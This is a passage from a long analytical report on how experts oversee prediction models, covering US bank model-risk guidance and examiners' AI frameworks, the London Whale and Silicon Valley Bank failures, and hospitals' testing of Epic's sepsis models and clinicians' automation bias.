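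A validator can learn more from the same 250 days by looking at when the exceptions happened. Four exceptions put a bank in the green zone whether they are months apart or all in one week. If they occurred at random, the chance of all four falling within five consecutive trading days would be about 1 in 161,000. A cluster like that suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent, which is when the bank most needs it. The validator would also look at the size of the losses. A loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $80 million each count as one exception, although only the second could threaten a small bank.

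More data would also help. Over 1,000 trading days, a correct model should have about 10 exceptions and the faulty one about 20. If the validator objects to any model with more than 14, the correct model fails about 8 percent of the time and the faulty one passes about 10 percent of the time, down from 44 percent. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and the bank may have changed its model or its trading during that time. Someone who knows the business has to decide how much of the old data still applies.

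A validator's most important contribution is to find weaknesses that a back-test does not reveal by counting exceptions, the days when losses exceed the model's estimate. A model that estimates risk from two calm years will probably pass the back-test for as long as the calm lasts. A validator who asks which years the data cover can object before any exceptions occur.

This freedom can also make the result worse. A validator under pressure can explain away seven exceptions as bad luck, whereas the rule at least forces the bank to discuss them. Comparisons of loan officers with algorithms also show that experts are not always better than a formula. The Basel Committee combined the rule with judgment in its yellow zone, where a bank can try to persuade its supervisor that something other than a bad model caused the exceptions.

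### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps most of this method but has less force and a narrower scope. Its introduction says that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. In a footnote, the agencies reserve the power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" resulting from poor model risk management.

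Like its replacement, SR 11-7 was not law. Under the 2021 regulations cited in the footnote, examiners already could not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the legal change is smaller than it looks. But many banks had treated SR 11-7 as mandatory, and managers who want to stop doing so can now quote the first few paragraphs of its replacement.

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business that is unusual for a community bank. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The OCC says the April notice also withdrew the agency's examiner booklet on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering.

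SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies say a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. They also announced that they would ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

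### New instructions for examiners

Examiners were asking banks about AI before they had new guidance on it. In June, Reuters reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were putting hard questions to banks (cited in Sexton, 2026, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*). On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for this work, Bulletin 2026-54, published as *Super Intelligence* (2026). A footnote defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, following an executive order that changed the government's vocabulary, so the term includes even an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

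The framework mostly concerns the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners are to focus on what would happen if a system failed and on how much it can do without a human, not on how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The agent might need tighter limits, closer human oversight and more independent validation.

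The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what a bank may write down about an agent, such as its purpose, which data and systems it can use, and when a human must review or suspend it. The framework separates a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. A human on the loop must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee with that authority may still be unable to intervene in practice if the agent makes 10,000 payments an hour.

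AI agents are harder to validate than credit models, and parts of the framework reflect this. An agent may respond differently to the same request, and its vendor may update it without warning, so a validation can quickly go out of date. The framework therefore lets banks adapt the frequency, scope and independence of their checks. It also recommends monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Looking beyond the average suits the lender's problem, where a good average hid a bad result for one group.

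Nearly all of this is optional. The OCC does not expect banks to measure themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks do not have to treat AI as a separate category of risk or set a separate limit on the AI risk they will accept. Even so, a bank that knows what the examiner may ask has a reason to prepare an answer. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely, although it is not binding.

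State regulators had moved first, on 16 September, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI framework for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed financial firms, including lenders, according to its press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The framework contains questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. It covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

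States supervise 79 percent of US banks by number, according to CSBS, though the very largest are mostly national banks under the OCC. The playbook could still make a big difference. Most state banks are far below $30 billion in assets, and many have no validation team, so an examiner with a list of questions may be the first outsider to ask how their AI works. Banks can prepare for the questions on the list, as with any checklist, but an examiner, unlike a written questionnaire, can follow up on a vague answer.

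### More judgment or less leverage

One view is that these changes give experts more room to use their judgment. SR 11-7 had started to turn into a checklist, at least in smaller banks. The OCC had to tell community banks that annual validation was not compulsory, which suggests that some banks or examiners believed it was. A validator who has to re-examine 200 minor models each year has less time for the one that could make the bank fail. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that low-risk uses of AI should get lighter oversight (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have tools they can use even without new rules.

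The opposite view is that the changes give validators less leverage. When a validator objects to a profitable model, the strongest argument is often that an examiner will object too. Under SR 26-2, the manager can reply that nobody will criticise the bank for departing from the guidance. The validator then has to argue that using the model would be unsafe or unsound, which is much harder to show for a single model before it has lost any money. The new guidance still says that validators need standing, but their standing depends partly on whether ignoring them has consequences.

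*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies on agentic AI. Within the industry, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that AI is moving faster than existing validation frameworks can handle, and urges banks to build their programmes around "the risk, not the footnote". A well-run bank will probably do that anyway, so the guidance matters more at banks whose managers would rather not do it.

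The disagreement is mainly about why banks listened to validators before 2026. If managers listened because good validation saves money, the new guidance should free up time and do little harm. If they listened because they feared the examiner, validators will lose more arguments. It would be useful to compare how many models validators delay or reject before and after April 2026. Two earlier failures suggest that even under the old arrangement, experts had less influence than they appeared to.

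### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, made trades so large that other traders called the person behind them the "London Whale". A task force of the bank's managers reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, that March.

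In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. The office already had a new value-at-risk model in development, and the bank's Model Review Group, a team of validators outside the office, approved it at the end of the month. The office's reported value-at-risk then fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without making the portfolio any safer.

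The task force found that the model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. Staff ran the model by copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another. The validators noticed this and called the process error-prone, but they approved the model on condition that the office automate it. According to the task force, the validators had no basis for thinking the office could do this in time, and nobody checked whether it had. They also accepted very limited back-testing. There was some evidence that pressure from the office sped up the review and made the validators more willing to overlook the flaws.

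One of the spreadsheets divided by the sum of two rates where the developer had meant to divide by their average. This halved the result and made the market look less volatile than it was. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its figure for the office's average value-at-risk in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

SR 11-7 was nine months old when the validators approved the model, and the bank had the kind of review it described. The validators were separate from the traders and knew enough to see that the process was unsafe. They missed the wrong formula, so a lack of expertise was part of the problem. But the unsafe process was already a good reason to withhold approval, and they instead approved the model on the condition that the process be automated, which nobody enforced. They could have insisted that the office keep the old model until the automation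 was ready, but that would have left the office in breach of its limit, which is presumably why it wanted the new model so soon.

Better validation might not have prevented the loss. According to the Senate investigators, the office breached five of its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank's managers ignored or raised those limits, and they might have done the same even if the value-at-risk figure had been correct. The bank reported some of the breaches to the OCC, whose examiners did not follow them up.

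### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review of its own performance that April. Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, led the review.

The bank had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. One of its models estimated how a change in rates would affect the value of the whole bank, and the results exceeded the bank's own limit. In April 2022 the bank changed the model to assume that customers would keep their deposits there longer, which lowered the risk the model showed. Like JPMorgan, it had exceeded a limit and changed the model without reducing the risk. Most of the deposits were above the amount that the government insures, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first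 sign of trouble.

Examiners had noticed many of the bank's problems. In late 2021 they issued six findings on how it managed the risk of running out of cash, and in November 2022 they told the bank that its simulations of interest-rate risk were unreliable. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. But examiners had continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory and had not finished lowering its rating for interest-rate risk. They had also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement that they never delivered.

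Barr's review found that supervisors did not fully understand how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank was as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The second failure is more worrying for expert review because the Federal Reserve had the legal power to order the bank to change, whereas JPMorgan's validators could be overruled by their own employer.

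The review partly blamed a change in policy. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before they acted. If that is right, it supports the view that softer guidance weakens experts even when their formal powers stay the same. The 31 open findings are on record, but the review's account of why nobody pressed them harder is an interpretation, and it is disputed. Bowman objected at the time that a single member of the Federal Reserve's board had produced the review and the other members had not reviewed it before publication. Barr was also assessing earlier officials' policies, which he wanted to change.

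### What examiner attention does to risk

We can't tell from two failures how often experts succeed, so economists have tried to measure examiners' effect across many banks. The two studies here are about bank supervision, and neither covers AI or model validators, but they are still some of the better evidence on whether attention from experts with authority changes what an organisation does.

Examiners spend more time on banks that are in trouble, so a simple comparison would make it look as if examiners caused the trouble. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, avoided this problem by studying an office relocation. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not go with it, and the number of examinations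 fell by roughly a third. Because the associations had not caused this drop, the researchers could compare their behaviour with that of associations whose supervisory offices had not moved.

With fewer examiners, the associations grew faster and put more money into risky property investments. Texas also had an oil and property boom, which might have encouraged risky lending under any supervisor. Commercial banks in the same states are a useful comparison because they faced the same economy under different supervisors. Many savings and loans in the 1980s had very little of their owners' money left to lose, which gave the owners a strong reason to gamble, so the loss of examiners probably did more harm there than it would at a healthy bank.

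*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) examines ordinary variation in how much attention supervisors give banks. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, and records of supervisors' time show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks near the top by size in one district might rank much lower in another, so the paper matches top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts.

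The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and more stable earnings, and they suffered less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or make less profit, which suggests that expert review need not slow a business down. Matching is weaker evidence than the office move, however, because top-ranked banks may differ from their matches in ways the data do not record. For instance, being the biggest bank in a region might itself make managers more cautious.

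Neither study separates the effect of examiners' judgment from the effects of the written procedures they follow and their power to order changes. An examiner works through a manual, asks questions that are not in it, and can order changes at a bank that gives poor answers. A validator inside a bank may have the same skill and manual but much less power, and so might reduce risk less.

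## What health rules check in a hospital's AI and what local testing finds

Hospitals, like lenders, use prediction models to rank people by risk, but no US health regulator routinely examines how a hospital validates its models. HIPAA protects the privacy and security of patient data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and some AI software counts as a device. Much of the AI in hospitals has passed no outside test of its accuracy, so the hospital's own staff have to test it.

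Suppose a hospital's software scores every patient for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. HIPAA requires the hospital to control who can see the scores and to protect them from hackers. HIPAA's Security Rule also requires "integrity", but only in the sense that nobody should improperly alter or destroy the data. If the software gives a low score to a patient who dies of sepsis the next day, the error does not breach HIPAA.

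### How HHS enforces HIPAA

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, enforces the law. It mostly responds to complaints and to breaches that organisations report, and it can negotiate a settlement, demand a corrective plan or impose a fine. Congress also requires it to audit organisations periodically, which can find a weakness before data is leaked. According to HHS, OCR audited 166 health plans, care providers and similar organisations in 2016 and 2017, along with 41 of their contractors.

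The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*, published in November 2024, found that the audits assessed only 8 of 180 HIPAA requirements. Two of the 8 came from the Security Rule's administrative safeguards, and none concerned physical or technical security. An organisation could therefore have completed an audit without anyone checking its locks or encryption. If failures were spread evenly across the 180 requirements, only about 4 percent of them would have been in scope.

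OCR also completed no audits after 2017, according to the inspector general's findings reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OCR missed opportunities to prevent health information breaches*. OCR told Congress that it lacked the money to start any in 2022. In July 2026, the inspector general closed three of its four recommendations as implemented, including one to extend the audits to physical and technical safeguards. The fourth was that OCR should adopt standards for ensuring that organisations correct the deficiencies an audit finds. The inspector general closed that one as unimplemented, so audits may now find more deficiencies that organisations are not made to correct.

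HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025 but had not finalized it as of December 2026. The proposal would require a simulated attack and a compliance audit every year, expand the rules on encryption, and end the option of substituting alternatives for "addressable" measures. HHS had projected a final version for May 2026, but it now classes the rule as a long-term action and has moved the date to July 2027 (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). The new date is also only a projection (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*).

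The draft also shows how hard it is to write a checklist that is both precise and durable. It would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" but doesn't name a source. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that organisations would have to guess what compliance means. The association, which represents companies that sell electronic health records, wants HHS to name a set of healthcare security practices that the department already publishes with industry. Auditors could more easily check compliance with those practices, but HHS last updated the main documents in 2023.

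HHS did finish an update to the separate HIPAA Privacy Rule in 2026. It covers how quickly patients get their records and how apps receive them (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). A hospital could comply fully with both this update and the proposed Security Rule without ever comparing a model's predictions with its patients' outcomes.

### What the FDA checks before a sale

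The FDA considers whether a device works, but most AI devices reach the market through its 510(k) pathway. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, and does not have to run a prospective test, in which researchers follow patients forward in time. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) counts 1,357 cleared AI devices, 78 percent of them in radiology. It warns that gaps in evidence can pass from one product to the next, because the older device may itself have had little testing.

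The public evidence is often limited. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found reports of clinical performance studies for half the devices at the time of authorisation, while the makers of another quarter said they had done none. Only 2 percent of the studies involved a randomised trial, and fewer than a third gave results by sex.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), researchers at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere examined whether FDA-authorised AI devices were more likely to be recalled if they lacked clinical validation. They matched the devices to the agency's recall database and used its public summaries to sort them into those with no reported validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a prospective trial. Of 950 devices, 60 had a total of 182 recall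 events, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without validation were more likely to be recalled, MedTech Dive reports.

An HHS spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers. A later analysis of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), also linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. It estimated that problems with how people used a device roughly tripled the recall rate, although the plausible range was from no effect to more than a tenfold increase.

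The two analyses agree on the direction of the link, but neither shows that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because a company that skips clinical studies may also be careless in other ways. Recalls, like corrected company accounts, reflect only the failures that someone noticed, so a device that misses a few extra tumours a year might never be recalled.

Some hospital software doesn't go through the FDA. A 2016 law exempts certain programs that advise clinicians, on conditions that include letting the clinician independently review the basis for the advice. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance in which it interpreted the exemption narrowly and treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. It relaxed parts of that guidance in January 2026, saying it would not enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA authorised its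 first AI sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024, after a prospective study that included an external validation group of 698 patients. By then hundreds of hospitals had been using another sepsis model for years, one the FDA had not reviewed before its release.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model, included with that software, that used data already in the record to calculate a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

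A University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published the first large independent test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The team measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

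Michigan Medicine used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that setting the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total, and only 843 of them involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33 percent. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

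Singh blamed Epic's definition of sepsis, not its calculations, and said the definition meant little to hospitals or patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified cases by billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

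Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said their threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and it recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also rejected the charge of secrecy. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company saying that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures.

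The point about the threshold is fair when applied to the number of alerts, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. But it would also have missed more than 67 percent of cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which summarises how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but it amounts to one such patient for every 38 the model flagged.

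Another Michigan study tested whether the model was picking up on doctors' suspicions (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began. The model therefore did no better than chance during the only period when an early warning could help.

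The model's AUC also varied between hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of nine. Malcom explains in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common and where more patients had several illnesses. An average from other hospitals could therefore greatly overstate how well the model would work at a cancer centre.

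Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined the results of outside tests of several Epic products in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | AUC from outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Original sepsis model | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
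| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for the Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, almost exactly matched the result of local testing, but its figure for the end-of-life tool did not. A buyer who saw only Epic's figures would have picked the end-of-life tool as the most accurate of the five.

### What changed in the second version

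Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients, and it did better than the original at every site. It also remained useful when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

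The alerts are still a burden, because a hospital would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The model caught 60 percent of cases at a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts.

These figures leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if no blood count was available and excluded anyone who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases. If the model catches 60 percent of the remaining cases, it gives a usable warning for about 42 percent of all sepsis cases. Many of the excluded patients may have been visibly ill on arrival, in which case a warning would have added little, but hospitals should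 know that the published sensitivity excludes them.

Epic reported that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. Some may have had good local results with the original. Nobody has to act on a published independent test, and a hospital needs staff and data to replace a model.

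Better accuracy does not guarantee better care either, because an accurate model achieves nothing if the team has learned to ignore it. A model that ranks patients poorly might still help if its alerts prompt a busy team to look again. Epic (2021) cites an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Another study found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model. Dutta and colleagues caution that this study compared periods before and after the change and used billing codes to find cases, so staff who had become more alert to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases.

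### What a local test involves

Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, before deciding whether to use it. The team included emergency doctors, an infectious-disease specialist and staff from the group's digital health department. They matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters from 2023.

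They then ran it silently for nearly six months in 2024, on 198,494 new encounters. The software stored a score every 15 minutes but did not show it to clinicians. Silent running prevents alerts from influencing the test's result. The Sepsis-3 definition depends partly on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues collected their data after the new model had gone live and acknowledge that this may have inflated its accuracy, though sepsis rates at their sites had not changed much.

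The team also had to decide what counted as sepsis. They applied three common definitions, which gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A vendor could truthfully quote the highest figure, but a hospital that used a different definition would see a lower one. The team also read 35 records to check that their database queries found the right patients.

Dutta and colleagues also judged the model's calibration relatively poor. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10 percent of the patients to whom it assigns a 10 percent risk go on to develop sepsis. Here a score of 60 did not mean a 60 percent risk, and no threshold produced alerts that were right more than half the time. A doctor who reads the score as a percentage would therefore overestimate the risk of sepsis.

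Subgroup checks test whether a good average hides poor performance for some patients or wards, as it did for self-employed borrowers in the lender's model. The AUC was 0.88 for white patients and 0.92 for Black patients. The difference between wards was larger. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and patients are harder for the model to tell apart. On this evidence, a hospital might use the alerts in one department but not the other.

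A hospital choosing a threshold has to decide how many flagged patients its staff can evaluate. At a score of 9, the model caught 82 percent of sepsis cases but flagged 21 percent of all encounters, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine flagged patients for each true case. The typical warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis began. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but someone who knows the wards has to judge whether the nurses could keep up.

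A hospital should also decide before launch what would make it withdraw the model. It might, for example, agree to switch off the alerts if they catch fewer than half of sepsis cases for two months in a row. Setting a limit gives staff a specific result to check for and makes it easier to stop a model they have come to rely on. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* reports that sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent across a group of hospitals early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the researchers who counted them urged hospitals to monitor their algorithms after launch.

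Monitoring is harder than silent testing because a working model changes the outcomes it predicts. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Wong and colleagues say this problem has no standard solution. A hospital can reduce it by having clinicians review a sample of cases, which again takes expert time.

### Why small hospitals seldom test

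Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. They cite a survey analysis by Paige Nong and others, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, which found that 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023, mostly from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of those hospitals, 61 percent had evaluated their models for accuracy on local data and 44 percent for bias. Hospitals that were financially healthy or belonged to a larger system were more likely to have evaluated their models.

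A federal survey for 2024 found higher figures. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82 percent reported some evaluation for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. A hospital that only looked at a vendor's chart and one that ran a six-month silent test might both answer yes, so the surveys' self-reported figures probably overstate how much serious testing hospitals do.

Money is part of the reason. An editorial published alongside the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models, but a small rural hospital may not employ any. Even with a data scientist, it would have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham test recorded 102 sepsis cases between them in nearly six months. If each had 51 and the model caught 60 percent of them, the margin of error would be about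 13 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 73 percent. At one of the group's two large academic hospitals, the margin would be about 2 points. If a minority group made up a tenth of the cases, the small hospital would have about five patients from which to estimate the model's sensitivity for that group.

Hospitals can get round this by pooling their data. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* tested Epic's Deterioration Index, including for bias, on 13,737 patients at eight Midwestern hospitals, some rural. The small hospitals at Mass General Brigham also benefited from a team they could not have afforded alone. An independent hospital does not automatically belong to such a group, and published results may not apply to it. Both 2026 evaluations of the new sepsis model tested versions trained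 on local data, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model performs without local training.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and the vendors' disclosures

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, tried to set a common minimum by publishing guidance on the responsible use of AI. It did so with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance's seven elements include a governance structure, quality monitoring, assessment of risk and bias, and confidential reporting of AI-related safety events. Under the guidance, hospitals should seek evidence from vendors of how they tested a tool, and keep checking the tool in use.

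The guidance is voluntary and separate from the standards a hospital must meet for accreditation. The two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, that certification would probably provide little evidence of whether a model works unless the assessor also asked for the hospital's own AUC, calibration and alert counts. Evidence on whether ordinary hospital accreditation improves care predates AI but gives some idea of what to expect.

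Federal rules on discrimination address the model's output more directly. HHS gave hospitals until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Complying takes some investigation, but the rule concerns unfair treatment, so a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone could satisfy it.

Large systems such as Mass General Brigham can measure a model's accuracy themselves, but a small independent hospital may have no evidence beyond what the vendor discloses. Since January 2025, federal certification rules for electronic records have required vendors to give customers standard information about their predictive tools, including the training data and any external validation. These disclosures would have shown a hospital how Epic defined sepsis before it switched on the original model, though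 someone there would still have had to understand why the definition mattered. In December 2025, HHS proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation. Paubox's *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates* reports that the department planned to issue a final rule in August 2026 trimming the certification requirements.

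## Clinicians who review AI outputs one at a time

A hospital that cannot test a model on its own patients can still ask a clinician to check each output before anyone acts on it. This is the most common form of expert oversight. It doesn't require a data scientist, and the hospital can tell patients that a professional made the final decision. How useful the check is depends on what the clinician does in the seconds or minutes available.

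### How a single review can fail

Suppose a doctor reviews an AI system's suggested diagnoses. The doctor sees a suggestion, forms a view of the patient, compares the two, and accepts or overrides the suggestion.

Software often shows its suggestion first, which weakens the clinician's review. A doctor who has already read "pneumonia" may look for signs of pneumonia and never form an independent view to compare with it. This automation bias is older than today's AI. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs.

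Comparing the two views takes time. A doctor with an hour to approve 200 outputs has 18 seconds for each. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, a doctor who approves everything will be right 198 times and may never hear about the other two, so careful checking can feel like wasted effort. People also defer more to an output that is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education.

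Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, alarm fatigue. When most alerts are wrong, as with the Epic sepsis model, staff learn to dismiss them all.

Doctors can often accept an AI suggestion with one click but have to explain an override, which makes accepting easier. Unwarranted overrides also do harm. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors trusted 67 wrong outputs from one reasoning model and distrusted 37 correct ones.

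### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed up to six written cases and could consult a language model's advice or ignore it. Half the doctors got correct advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

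The doctors who received correct advice scored 84.9 percent, and those exposed to the errors scored 14 points lower, according to Bhargav Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx*. The gap was 18.3 points for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points.

Patel misreads this as a reduction "from AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice. The trial measured the reduction caused by errors in that advice, and had no group of doctors working unaided. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But it clearly didn't make the doctors reliable reviewers, even though errors in half the cases should have given them some reason for suspicion.

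Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
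|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
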